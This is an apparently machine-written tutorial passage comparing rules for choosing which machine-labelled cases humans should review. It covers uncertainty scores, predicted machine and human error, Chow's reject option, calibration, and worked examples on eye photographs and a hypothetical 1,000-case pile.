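# Choosing which cases humans should review: model uncertainty compared with predicted machine and human error

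## What is decided when some cases go to a person and the rest to a machine?

Hospitals, banks and online platforms use software to label cases that people used to label one at a time. For example, it may label an X-ray as healthy or not, or a loan applicant as a good or bad risk. The software can label every case, but people have time to check only some of its answers. A *triage rule* determines which cases a person reviews and which keep the machine's answer.

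Triage rules differ mainly in what they try to predict. Some select cases where the machine's confidence in its own answer is low. Others use separate predictions of where the machine will be wrong, where people will be wrong, or both. Choosing the wrong cases can leave the machine's mistakes uncorrected, or send reviewers answers that are already right, which they can't improve and may change to wrong ones.

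### A pile of eye photographs

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels of the retina caused by high blood sugar. It remains a leading cause of blindness, but doctors can treat it if they catch it early. They look for it in photographs of the back of the eye and grade them from 1 (no disease) to 5. Grade 3 and above is "referable", meaning that the patient needs a specialist at once. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) studied triage on this task in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*.

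Raghu and colleagues trained a *classifier*, a program that sorts inputs into categories. For each photograph, it gives a probability to each of the five grades. The probabilities for grades 3, 4 and 5 add up to a *score* between 0 and 1, written m. A photograph is labelled referable if its score is at or above a *threshold*, and not referable if it is below. The threshold need not be 0.5. They set it so that the machine referred as many patients as the doctors' majority votes did, which kept the load on specialists the same.

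Counting mistakes requires an answer to treat as the truth, called the *reference label*. In the eye study, several doctors discussed each test photograph and agreed on a grade. That grade is a proxy for the truth, so when the doctors are wrong, a correct machine label counts as an error.

*Human error* is the probability that the reviewer's label on a given case is wrong. If two of five doctors contradict the agreed verdict on a photograph, human error on that photograph is 40%. *Machine error* is the same probability for the machine, but it is harder to define because a trained network gives the same photograph the same score every time. Raghu and colleagues therefore varied the number of referrals. They drew one doctor's grade per photograph at random, counted the referrals, and labelled that many of the network's top-scoring photographs referable. They repeated this 2,000 times and defined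 a photograph's machine error as the share of draws in which its label was wrong.

A *review budget* is the share or number of cases that people have time to review. Raghu and colleagues measured theirs in grades given by doctors. Unlike a count of cases, this shows how automating some cases frees doctors to give second opinions on others. Suppose doctors can supply 1,000 grades for 1,000 photographs. If the machine alone handles 600 photographs, the other 400 can have two grades each, with 200 grades left over for the photographs that look hardest.

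Every rule below works by giving each case a *triage score*, ranking the pile by it, and spending the budget from the top.

### Three ways to rank the pile

An *uncertainty rule* ranks cases by how uncertain the model's output is. With two possible labels, a simple measure is m(1−m), where m is the model's probability for one of them. It peaks at 0.25 when m is 0.5 and falls to 0.09 at 0.1 or 0.9 and to about 0.01 at 0.99. With more labels, the usual choice is to review the cases where the model's highest probability for any label is lowest. This approach needs no data about reviewers and, as *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) points out, no retraining. However, wrong answers that the model gives with high confidence, called *confident errors*, go unreviewed.

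A *machine-error rule* ranks cases by a separate prediction of how likely the machine is to be wrong. In the eye study, a small second network learned to predict, from the main network's internal summary of a photograph, whether the main network's label matched the doctors' grades. The rule needs cases where someone can mark the machine's answer right or wrong, preferably cases the machine did not train on, because its mistakes on those are more like the ones it will make in use.

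A *difference rule* ranks cases by predicted machine error minus predicted human error and gives the top of the list to people. (Raghu and colleagues subtract the other way round and give the top to the machine, which divides the cases the same way.) It needs everything a machine-error rule needs, plus a record of how people label the same kind of case. For the eye photographs, this meant at least two doctors' grades per image. The researchers split each image's grades into two halves, took a verdict from each half, and trained a network to predict whether the halves would disagree. Disagreement is an imperfect stand-in for error because doctors can also agree on the wrong answer.

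An example in *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) shows why human error matters when choosing which cases to send to a person. A model that screens for melanoma is very inaccurate on melanomas without pigment, so a rule based only on the model's performance sends them to a doctor. If the doctor is even less accurate on these cases, it would be better to keep the model's answer.

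A machine and a person can have similar average accuracy but differ more on particular kinds of case. Sun, Strong and Noble (2026), in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, compared an AI system with radiologists on 324 chest X-rays. The AI was right on 92.0% of labels and the radiologists' pooled readings on 91.9%, but the AI's lead was clearly larger for some conditions, including fractures and enlarged hearts. Such differences don't guarantee that a rule for assigning cases will improve accuracy. The model that Sun and colleagues trained to choose between the AI and an unaided radiologist reached only 92.0%, no better than the AI alone.

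### Calibration and ranking quality

A classifier's *confidence* is the probability it assigns to the label it chooses. The classifier is *calibrated* if, for every confidence level c, a share c of its answers at that level are correct. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) illustrates this with ten answers at a confidence of 0.7. The model is calibrated at that level if seven of them are correct, but not if only four are.

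*Ranking quality* is the chance that a triage score puts a random wrong answer above a random right one. It depends only on the order of the scores, not their size. Statisticians call it the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), and random guessing scores 0.5.

A model can do well on one and badly on the other. Take ten invented photographs:

| Confidence | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
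|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label right? | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | no | no | no |

The machine's average confidence is 0.945, but it is right only six times in ten, so it is badly overconfident. Its confidence scores still rank the answers well. In 22 of the 24 possible pairs of a wrong answer and a right one, the wrong answer has the lower confidence, which gives an AUROC of 0.92. Doctors with time to review three photographs would start with the lowest confidence and find three mistakes. They would reach the fourth, a confident error at 0.95, only if they had time for six. A model that gave all ten answers a confidence of 0.6 would be perfectly calibrated on these photographs but useless for triage, because the doctors couldn't use its scores to decide which photograph to review first.

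An uncertainty rule can therefore work with inaccurate numbers, provided they put the cases in the right order. A difference rule is more sensitive to such errors, because it subtracts one probability from another and the two must share a scale. The confidences in the table imply machine errors between 1% and 10%. If predicted human error on the same photographs ranged from 5% to 40%, it would largely determine the order, and the machine's real mistakes would have little effect. Raghu and colleagues had this scale problem with their own network and used the 2,000 draws to get around it.

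They treated poor calibration as a well-known fault of deep neural networks, citing Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. A common measure is the expected calibration error, which is found by sorting the answers into bins by confidence, taking the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaging the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it. With all ten photographs in one bin, the error is 0.345. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reports that some later families of image classifier are both highly accurate and well calibrated, so calibration needs to be measured for each model.

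### Reading a deferral curve

A *deferral curve* plots the combined error of machine and reviewers against the share of cases reviewed. At its left end the machine works alone, at its right end people do. Send the ten photographs to doctors in order of confidence, lowest first, and suppose that a doctor has a one-in-five chance of being wrong on any of them:

| Photographs reviewed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
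|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected combined error | 40% | 32% | 24% | 16% | 18% | 20% | 12% | 14% | 16% | 18% | 20% |

The fourth and fifth reviews raise the error rate, because the doctors are re-labelling photographs that the machine had right. The sixth catches the confident error and brings the curve to its lowest point, and every later review raises the error rate again. Picking photographs at random would give a straight line from 40% down to 20%. After three reviews, the error rate is 34% on that line and 16% on the curve, so the ranking lowers it by 18 percentage points.

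Raghu and colleagues plot the share of cases automated, so their published curves run in the opposite direction to this one. They also hold the total number of doctors' grades fixed, so automating some photographs leaves more grades for the rest. Part of any dip in the curve comes from these extra opinions and would appear, to some degree, even with a mediocre choice of cases.

### Risk and uncertainty

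In an emergency room, triage means seeing the sickest patients first. Triage of the eye photographs would rank them by m, and so by *risk*, meaning how likely disease is. The rules above produce quite different lists because they rank by how likely a mistake is, or by how much a reviewer would improve on the machine.

If three photographs have scores of 0.97, 0.55 and 0.08, ranking them by risk puts the 0.97 first. If the scores are reasonably accurate, the doctor who reviews that photograph will nearly always confirm the machine's conclusion. Ranking by m(1−m), where m is the score, gives values of 0.03, 0.25 and 0.07, so the 0.55 comes first and the 0.97 last. Madras and colleagues describe the same idea using two thresholds. The machine answers no below the lower one and yes above the upper one, and a person decides the cases in between.

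Ranking by risk also catches few of the diseased cases that the machine misses. A diseased eye with a score of 0.2 sits far down the list, and if the threshold is above 0.2, the patient goes home. A clinic may still have good reasons to review high scores early, most obviously urgency, but these concern treatment and do little to identify where the machine errs.

### From the reject option to the automation problem

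The idea that a machine might decline to answer predates all of these applications. In 1957 C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, was working on machines that read printed numerals from business documents, and gave them a way to "reject if the data are ambiguous". In a second paper, from 1970, he showed how much accuracy an ideal reading machine gains by rejecting more. Agrawala (1977) reprinted both papers in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*.

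Chow's rule follows from comparing the expected cost of accepting a reading with the cost of rejecting it. Let p be the probability of the most likely character, and let an error cost 1, a correct reading 0 and a rejection t. Accepting the reading has an expected cost of 1−p, so the machine should reject it when 1−p is greater than t, which means when p is below 1−t. If a misread cheque costs 100 dollars and a manual inspection costs 10, then t is 0.1 and every reading with a confidence below 0.9 goes to inspection. Chow proved that the same rule gives the fewest errors for any fixed rate of rejection, so it also applies when a budget limits the number of inspections. He also showed that t is the marginal rate at which rejections reduce errors. When t is 0.1, the next ten rejections remove about one error.

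All of this assumes that the probabilities are correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities are only estimates. In another paper in Agrawala's collection, Keinosuke Fukunaga and David Kessell tested Chow's corollary that the error rate can be calculated from the rejections alone, without checking any answers. When the model was fitted to limited data, the calculated rate was far below the actual error rate.

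The reject option also falls short of triage in a way that better probabilities would not fix. Chow's rule assigns a fixed penalty to each rejection and ignores what the inspector then does with the character. Much later work also leaves out what happens after a rejection. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (Pugnana, Perini and colleagues, 2024) compares 18 methods for abstaining and describes the two standard aims: answer as many cases as possible within a limit on error, or make as few errors as possible while answering a set share. Both aims count only errors on the cases that the machine keeps. For the ten photographs above, that error reaches zero once the doctors have taken six and stays there as they take more, while the combined error climbs from 12% to 20%.

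In *learning to defer*, as Madras and colleagues define it, a model learns for each case whether to answer or to pass it to a particular decision-maker, and the penalty for passing is that decision-maker's expected loss on the case. If that loss is the same on every case, the problem reduces to rejection with a fixed penalty. Chow's framing is therefore sufficient when the inspector is flawless or equally fallible on every case. *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2023) identifies the constant penalty as the gap in the earlier work, since it leaves out how good the expert is. A fixed penalty may be quite reasonable when there is no expert to model, as is often the case in *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026), where abstaining can mean falling back on a default ranking or withholding an automated action.

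Raghu and colleagues put the matter more broadly in 2019. Debate about automation, they argued, had treated it as a contest over average accuracy, after which the winner takes every case. They proposed to treat the division of cases as part of the problem. Split the pile into a set S for the machine and a set T for people, give each case x in T some amount of human effort k, and choose the split and the efforts to minimise

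(sum of machine error over S) + (sum of human error over T, given effort k on each case),

with the total effort no greater than the budget. Full automation is the solution in which T is empty, and the old arrangement is the one in which S is empty. Nothing guarantees that either is best, and on the eye photographs a mixture made fewer mistakes than both. The formula also changes what is worth improving. A better classifier lowers the machine's errors, but a better forecast of who will err on which photograph lowers the total with the same classifier and the same doctors. Raghu and colleagues thought it possible that the larger return now lay there, given how little work had gone into it.

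## Which cases would an ideal rule send for review?

Suppose a clinic knew the machine error and the human error on every case but couldn't review them all. The choice of which cases to review would then have an exact solution. No clinic can apply this solution directly, but comparing a practical triage rule with it shows how many errors the rule leaves and why.

### From total error to a ranking

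Write M(x) for the machine error on case x and H(x) for the human error. Every case ends up with one label, either the machine's or the reviewer's, so the expected number of wrong labels is

(sum of M(x) over the cases kept) + (sum of H(x) over the cases reviewed).

With no reviews at all, the total is the sum of M(x) over the whole pile. Sending case x to a reviewer takes M(x) off the total and adds H(x). The total is therefore also

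(sum of M(x) over all cases) − (sum of M(x) − H(x) over the cases reviewed).

No triage rule can change the first sum, so the best rule makes the second sum as large as possible by sending the k cases with the largest M(x) − H(x) for review. Any other set would include a case with a smaller difference than one left out, and swapping the two would lower the total error. If the differences turn negative before the budget runs out, the clinic should stop reviewing, because each further review would add more errors than it removes.

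Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021), in *Differentiable Learning Under Triage*, proved a general version of this as their Theorem 3. It covers any *loss*, meaning any numerical penalty for a wrong label, and a budget that limits the share of cases reviewed to b. For any fixed model, the best policy reviews a case when

(expected machine loss) − (expected human loss) > t.

The budget determines the threshold t, which rises as the budget tightens and is 0 when people have time for every case worth reviewing. We can prove this by rewriting the total as above, adding a penalty of t for each review, and choosing whichever option adds less to the new total for each case separately. The only complication is that many cases may sit exactly at the threshold, in which case the clinic can choose among them arbitrarily until the budget runs out.

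Expected human loss has to include disagreement between reviewers. Suppose the right value for a measurement is 5, and one doctor says 4 and another says 6. Their average is correct, but whichever doctor gets the case will be off by 1. Okati and colleagues showed that, under squared error, using the average answer in place of individual answers understates the human loss.

*When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* starts from a price for each review instead of a budget. It considers a cheap program that can pass cases to an expensive one at a fixed cost c. With a reviewer in place of the expensive program, its Proposition 3.1 gives the rule: review when

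(probability that the reviewer is right) − (probability that the machine is right) > c.

The left side equals M(x) − H(x), so this is the same ranking with c as the threshold. Like the penalty t in Chow's rule, c is measured in units of errors.

### A thousand cases and 200 reviews

The hypothetical example below has four groups of cases, and people have time to review 200 cases. Within each group, every case has the same error rates.

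| Group | Cases | Machine error | Human error | Difference (percentage points) | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 1% | 3% | −2 | 0.99 |
| B | 200 | 30% | 28% | 2 | 0.70 |
| C | 100 | 40% | 5% | 35 | 0.95 |
| D | 100 | 25% | 5% | 20 | 0.75 |

Group B might be blurred photographs that neither doctors nor the machine can diagnose reliably. Group C might show an unusual but harmless feature that doctors recognise and the machine mistakes for disease. The machine's stated confidence is accurate for groups A, B and D. For C it is 0.95, but the machine is right only 60% of the time.

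| Triage rule | Cases reviewed | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | none | 131 |
| Uncertainty rule | all of B | 127 |
| Perfect machine-error rule | all of C, half of B | 94 |
| Perfect difference rule | all of C and D | 76 |
| People alone | all 1,000 | 84 |

The uncertainty rule uses all 200 reviews on B, where confidence is lowest. Doctors find these cases almost as hard as the machine does, so the reviews remove only four errors. The machine-error rule uses 100 reviews on C, which remove 35 errors, and the other 100 on B, which remove two. The difference rule also reviews C, but uses its other 100 reviews on D. The machine is wrong less often on D than on B, but doctors are much better than the machine there, so these reviews remove 20 errors. The difference rule leaves fewer errors with 200 reviews than doctors alone do with 1,000, partly because the machine still handles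 group A.

The uncertainty rule leaves 51 more errors than the difference rule. Overconfidence on C accounts for 33 of them. If the stated confidence on C were an accurate 0.60, the uncertainty rule would review C first and make the same choices as the perfect machine-error rule. The other 18 come from ignoring human error, which puts B ahead of D. The split is the same whichever fault the clinic fixes first. If it subtracted human error but still trusted the stated confidence, it would review D and half of B and leave 109 errors, 18 fewer than the uncertainty rule's 127. Correcting the confidence on C would then remove the other 33. In other piles the two faults could interact, and the split would depend on the order.

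Knowing human error alone doesn't help much either, because review reduces errors only where the machine is wrong more often than the doctors. If a clinic gave doctors the cases they are best at, they would review group A, where they are wrong 3% of the time and the machine is wrong 1% of the time. Doing 200 reviews there would raise total errors from 131 to 135. Giving doctors the cases they find hardest, group B, would leave 127 errors, the same as the uncertainty rule.

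The difference ranking also shows how many cases are worth reviewing. The first 100 reviews remove 35 errors and the next 100 remove 20. Reviewing all of B removes only four more, and the total reaches its minimum of 72 errors after 400 reviews. Reviewing the remaining 600 cases would add 12 errors. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, prove that returns always diminish in this way under the ideal rule, and that a larger review budget adds cases to the list without dropping any.

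Counting each review as equivalent to c errors can select the same cases as a budget. Any c between 0.02 and 0.20 selects C and D, which is 200 reviews. At c = 0.1, wrongly leaving a case from C to the machine adds the equivalent of 0.25 errors on average, while wrongly reviewing one from B adds 0.08. In general, as *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* shows, the loss from a wrong choice is the distance between c and the case's difference in expected machine and human error. A practical rule can therefore misjudge many borderline cases with little loss, but missing a group like C causes a large one.

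### Unequal costs

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a version of Chow's rule for a reviewer who makes mistakes. If an error costs L, a review costs c in the same currency, and the reviewer is wrong with probability r, review pays when the machine's probability of being right is below

1 − r − c/L.

In the earlier cheque example, where c/L is 0.1, the threshold falls from 0.90 to 0.85 if the inspector is wrong 5% of the time, because some inspections that were barely worth their cost no longer are.

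When r is zero, this reduces to Chow's rule. *A Decision-Aware Evaluation Protocol for Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) uses that simpler objective and describes every deferral policy as implicitly ranking cases by the probability that the model's prediction is wrong. That ranking works when every review carries the same penalty, but not when reviewers' accuracy varies, as groups B and D show.

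Some errors also cost more than others. Yu and colleagues studied a program that uses weather and river flow to predict whether the Columbia River is above 18°C, a temperature that can harm salmon. In their main scenario, missing a hot day costs 100, a false alarm costs 3 and a review costs 1. If the reviewer is perfect, a "safe" prediction is worth reviewing when its chance of being wrong exceeds 1%, but a "hot" prediction is worth reviewing only when that chance exceeds 33%. A "safe" prediction with a 2% chance of error should therefore be reviewed before a "hot" prediction with a 30% chance. These costs are illustrative, but whenever costs differ, the ideal rule ranks cases by the expected cost that a review saves rather than by the number of errors it prevents.

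They also worked out that reviewing a list of cases reduces errors only if the reviewer is more accurate on those cases than the machine. For one list in the river study, their formula put the break-even accuracy at 93.05%, and in the test it fell between 90% and 95%. Overall accuracy can be a poor guide to accuracy on a particular list. In the 1,000-case pile, people are right on 91.6% of cases and the machine on 86.9%, but people lead by only two points on group B, and the machine is ahead on group A.

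Raghu and colleagues allow for another kind of asymmetry. An institution may mind a machine's error more than a person's, perhaps because it is harder to notice and correct. They multiply machine errors by a weight λ, so that the quantity to minimise becomes

λ × (sum of machine error over the cases kept) + (sum of human error over the cases reviewed).

The triage score is then λM(x) − H(x). As λ grows, human error has less effect on the order, and the ideal ranking approaches that of a perfect machine-error rule. With λ at 5, the scores in the pile are 1.95 for C, 1.22 for B, 1.20 for D and 0.02 for A. B now ranks just above D, so the best 200 reviews are all of C and half of B. Group A's score is also positive, so it would be worth reviewing if there were time. However large λ is, it adds nothing to the score of a case where the machine makes no errors. Raghu and colleagues point out that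 such cases should stay automated even when machine errors are very serious.

### Cases that are hard to fix or slow to review

A reviewer may recognise that an answer is wrong and still be unable to correct it. In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) therefore define an answer's review value as the risk that it is wrong, multiplied by how easily someone could fix it and how serious the error is, then divided by the cost of review. They tested this on 720 answers about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them wrong, with a budget of 144 reviews. Ranking by risk alone caught about 142 wrong answers, and ranking by review value caught 144. But only about 43 of the errors caught by the risk ranking could be repaired using the available evidence, compared with about 102 for the review-value ranking.

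No people took part in this test. The researchers created the errors and set a rule for which types were repairable, counting wrong numbers as repairable but not overstated conclusions. The result shows how much the choice of score can matter when some errors are easier to fix than others, but not how often real reviewers would succeed.

Unequal review times complicate the ranking. Suppose a doctor has ten minutes. Reviewing one case takes six minutes and saves 0.36 expected errors, while reviewing either of two others takes five minutes and saves 0.25. The six-minute case saves the most per minute, but choosing it leaves too little time for either of the others, which together would save 0.50. Computer scientists call this a knapsack problem, and finding the exact best set can require comparing combinations. Ranking by saving per minute is still a good approximation for a large pile, since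 it loses at most the saving from about one case.

### How much effort each case deserves

The derivation assumes that every review takes the same effort. In Raghu and colleagues' wider objective, the effort k can differ from case to case, and human error becomes f(x,k). The effort might be minutes of one doctor's time or the number of doctors who give an opinion. The right amount for a case depends on how quickly extra effort reduces error, which may vary a lot between cases. For example, one photograph may become clear at a second look, while another stays ambiguous however many doctors see it.

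Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, give a simple formula for this in the case of a person checking an AI's draft. After r hours of review, the probability that an error remains is

p∞ + (p₀ − p∞)e^(−κr),

where p₀ is the probability of an error before review, p∞ is the part that no amount of review removes, and κ is the reviewer's skill. Suppose that each hour halves the removable part and that p∞ is 4%. A draft that starts at 40% falls to 22% after one hour and 13% after two. A draft that starts at 20% falls to 12% after one hour. A reviewer with two hours should spend both on the riskier draft, because the second hour there removes nine percentage points and the first hour on the other draft removes only eight.

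The time that automation frees should go wherever the next hour removes the most expected error. Choosing hour by hour works here because each extra hour on a draft helps less than the one before. With a panel of doctors, later opinions can help more than the first. In group B, one doctor is wrong 28% of the time, only two points better than the machine. If three doctors voted and their mistakes were independent, the majority would be wrong about 19% of the time, 11 points better than the machine. Suppose the clinic has already reviewed C and D and has time for another 200 opinions. One opinion on each case in B would remove four errors, while three opinions on each of 66 cases would remove about seven. Doctors may well make the same mistake on the same blurred photograph, which would shrink the gain, but a rule based only on the benefit of the first opinion would miss the gain that remained.

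Finding the exact optimum would require knowing f for every case at every level of effort. Raghu and colleagues use a simpler method that gives all reviewed cases the same effort. If the budget is one doctor's grade per case in the pile and doctors review a share β of the cases, each reviewed case gets 1/β grades, so reviewing half the pile gives two grades per case. Each case's score is M(x) − f(x,1/β). Because the score depends on the share reviewed, they try a range of shares to see which gives the best result.

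The weight given to effort can also change during the day. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, time spent on one task delays every task waiting behind it. When the queue grows, the best response is to check fewer drafts and spend less time on each, which amounts to raising c in the ideal rule.

### What the derivation holds fixed

Theorem 3 gives the best triage rule for a particular model, and a different model needs a different rule. Okati and colleagues illustrated this by fitting a simple curve to 72 artificial data points. A model trained to label every point had an average loss of 0.0053 on its own and 0.0020 with its ideal triage rule. They then trained a model together with its triage rule, so that it didn't have to fit the points people would handle, and the loss fell to 0.0009. With the old model's rule, the new model's loss was 0.0031. A clinic that updates its classifier but keeps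 its old triage rule could lose accuracy in the same way.

The derivation also assumes that a reviewer's label replaces the machine's, but a system could instead combine the two. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, prove that if the system updates its probabilities correctly, the value of asking a person is the expected benefit from changing the decision. An answer that doesn't change the decision therefore has no value, even if it is informative.

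Suppose that each case in group A has two possible labels and that the doctor's mistakes are unrelated to the machine's. When a doctor who is right 97% of the time disagrees with a machine that is right 99% of the time, the machine's label is still about 75% likely to be correct. A system that combined the two answers would keep the machine's label, so reviewing group A would waste time but add no errors. Under the same assumptions, reviewing the whole pile would leave 72 errors instead of 84. Combining answers this way requires accurate probabilities. In group C, the stated confidence of 0.95 equals the doctor's accuracy, so a system that used it would treat a disagreement as a tie, although the doctor would nearly always be right.

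Shah and colleagues tested the idea on chest X-rays with five radiologists. When missed disease and false alarms counted equally, readings that improved the machine's prediction more also tended to affect the decision more. They then made a false alarm count five times as much as a miss, so the system would act only if the probability of disease was at least five-sixths. In the tenth of cases where radiologist and machine disagreed most, the radiologist's answer had no estimated value for the decision 97.4% of the time, on average. Sending people the cases on which they are most likely to contradict the machine can therefore waste most of the available reviews.

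Finally, the derivation assumes that reviewing one case doesn't affect human error on the next. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a mammography study of 197 radiologists whose specificity, the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared, fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. If human error rose by that much, reviewing group B would no longer help, but reviewing group C would keep most of its benefit. The paper adapts the ideal rule by comparing the machine's accuracy with the reviewer's accuracy at that moment.

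If the reviews themselves cause the tiredness, adjusting for the time of day isn't enough. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) simulates reviewers who improve as they warm up and then decline as their workload grows. One simulated reviewer starts at 90% accuracy, reaches 100% and then falls towards 70%. Only cases sent to the reviewer add to the workload, so each review affects the accuracy of later ones. If a review raised the error rate on each of the next 100 reviews by a hundredth of a percentage point, the increases would add up to one percentage point, half of what a review in group B gains. The clinic could then no longer judge each case separately. Zhang and colleagues instead treat triage as a sequence of linked decisions.

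### The quantities that nobody observes

Nobody can look up M(x) or H(x) for a new case. Okati and colleagues note that they can't compute their rule directly for such a case, because it depends on averages over the possible true labels and human answers, so they train another model to imitate the rule's choices.

Reviewing a case doesn't reveal these probabilities either. A doctor who labels a photograph correctly might have had a 5% or a 28% chance of getting it wrong. Estimating that chance requires reference labels and either several doctors' answers on that photograph or answers on many similar ones. Once a triage rule is in use, the records also lack doctors' answers for the cases left to the machine.

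The ideal rule uses each case's group but not who will be wrong on that case. With 200 reviews, 76 is the lowest number of errors anyone can expect from that information, and the difference rule achieves it. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* describes a benchmark that uses the true label and both answers, and defers only when the first answer is wrong and the second is right. If human and machine mistakes are independent within each group of the 1,000-case pile, about 111 cases meet that condition, and reviewing only those would leave about 20 errors.

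Better information about the cases could lower that figure. Suppose that group B contains two kinds of photograph, 100 of each, and that doctors are wrong on 6% of one kind and 50% of the other. The average is still 28%, and the machine is still wrong on 30% of each. Reviewing the 100 photographs that doctors read well would remove 24 errors, four more than reviewing D, and bring the total down to 72. A clinic that knew only the average for B would leave all of B to the machine.

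## When can a model's own uncertainty choose the cases?

Nobody can observe the quantities in the ideal ranking, so an uncertainty rule uses the model's confidence instead and ignores human error. This can work well if low confidence identifies the model's mistakes, reviewers do better than the model on those cases, and all mistakes are about equally serious.

### Scores from a classifier

If p is the probability of a label, and m is the probability of one of two labels, the usual triage scores are:

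| Score | Formula | Cases reviewed first |
|---|---|---|
| Variance (two labels) | m(1−m) | m is close to 0.5 |
| Highest probability | 1 − max p | No label has a high probability |
| Entropy | −Σ p ln p | The probability is spread over many labels |
| Ensemble disagreement (two labels) | Standard deviation of m across models | The models' probabilities differ |

An *ensemble* is a group of models that learn the same task, for example from different random starting points.

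With two labels, the variance, highest probability and entropy all put cases in the same order, because each depends only on how far m is from 0.5. Using different cut-offs can make these measures seem to disagree. In *Auxiliary uncertainty signals for LLM-assisted systematic review screening*, Rahgozar and Mortezaagha (2026) tried two cut-offs on a classifier that sorts medical papers by whether they belong in a literature review. The first flagged papers where the two labels' probabilities differed by less than 0.15, which was 14.5% of them. The second flagged papers with an entropy above 90% of the maximum, which was 42.2%, including every paper flagged by the first. The second flagged more because its entropy cut-off corresponds to a probability difference of about 0.37.

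With more than two labels, different uncertainty scores can rank cases differently. Suppose the machine gives one photograph probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 for two labels, and another 0.6 for one label and 0.1 for each of four others. If these probabilities are accurate, the machine is wrong on the first photograph 50% of the time and on the second 40% of the time. A score based on the highest probability correctly ranks the first photograph as more uncertain. Entropy ranks the second as more uncertain (1.23 against 0.69) because it also measures how the remaining probability is spread among labels that the machine didn't choose.

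### Scores from a language model

A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. If the whole answer is one token, such as "yes", its probability can serve as the confidence score. Longer answers are harder to score this way because the probability of a correct answer is split among its possible wordings. Two other scores need only the model's text. *Stated confidence* is the number the model gives when asked how likely its answer is to be right. *Agreement* is the share of answers that match when the model is asked the same question repeatedly.

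*Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) compared stated confidence with token probabilities in tests of up to 18 models that graded written text. Stated confidence was the better score on leading post-2025 commercial models, despite its reputation for being too high and clustering at round numbers.

Repeating a question may reveal little about a model's uncertainty. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) studied JEV, a commercial model that judges other models' answers and returns a verdict with probabilities but no explanation. In 96 repeated requests, JEV never changed its verdict. When it had to pick the better of two answers, swapping their order changed 3.7% of its verdicts on an easier test set and 11.1% on a harder one. JEV's confidence was below 0.9 in 92 of the 95 changed verdicts, so checking both orders added little that its confidence didn't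 already show. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, by contrast, about half of the changed verdicts had a confidence of 0.9 or more, and averaging the two orders raised its ranking quality from 0.817 to 0.905.

### Ranking errors without calibration

As with the ten invented photographs, poor calibration needn't harm a rule that uses only the order of the scores. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4.1 got 53% of 554 decisions right, but its average confidence, measured by token probability, was 97%. The researchers corrected this overconfidence with temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. Average confidence fell to 53%, and the expected calibration error fell from 0.442 to 0.157. Ranking quality changed little, from 0.644 to 0.623, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Reviewers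 who started with the model's least confident decisions would have found mistakes at about the same rate before and after the correction.

A fixed cut-off does depend on calibration. Automating every answer with confidence above 0.9 would have exempted most of GPT-4.1's uncorrected answers from human review, although 47% of all its answers were wrong.

More recent models can also be badly calibrated and still rank cases usefully. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list open mathematical conjectures that, by its own estimate, it had at least an even chance of settling. It then tried to settle them. On the 87 conjectures that passed the researchers' checks, its average stated chance of success was 62%, but it settled only nine, or 10%. Its forecasts still had a ranking quality of 0.714. It settled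 4 of the 17 conjectures it had given at least a 75% chance, and 5 of the other 70. Nine successes are too few to estimate ranking quality precisely, and forecasts made before starting work may be more or less reliable than confidence in a finished answer.

Ranking is harder when a model gives nearly every answer the same high confidence. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models on questions whose evidence was sometimes buried. In the buried condition, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence for 118 of its 123 answers. Those 118 averaged 98% confidence, but only 81% were right. Reviewing the other five answers would catch four mistakes and leave about 22. Using confidence to find the rest would depend on small differences, such as 97% versus 99%. Anthropic's Fable 5 spread its answers over more of the scale and was close to calibrated when the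 evidence was clean.

*The Confidence Gate Theorem* gives a condition for when raising the confidence cut-off won't lower the average accuracy of the answers the machine keeps. The machine must be no more accurate, on average, on the cases each increase removes than on the cases that remain. If it is more accurate on the removed cases, average accuracy falls. Anyone with some labelled cases can check this by sorting them into confidence bands and looking for a band where the machine is more accurate than it is on the cases above that band.

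The paper reports this check on 10,000 hospital stays that a model had assigned to care pathways. From the lowest confidence band to the highest, accuracy was 23%, 36%, 65%, 86% and 94%. Although the score ranked the bands correctly, the top band held only 233 stays and the bottom band held 5,561, so a hospital that wanted 90% accuracy could automate only a small part of the work.

### When reviewers struggle on the same cases

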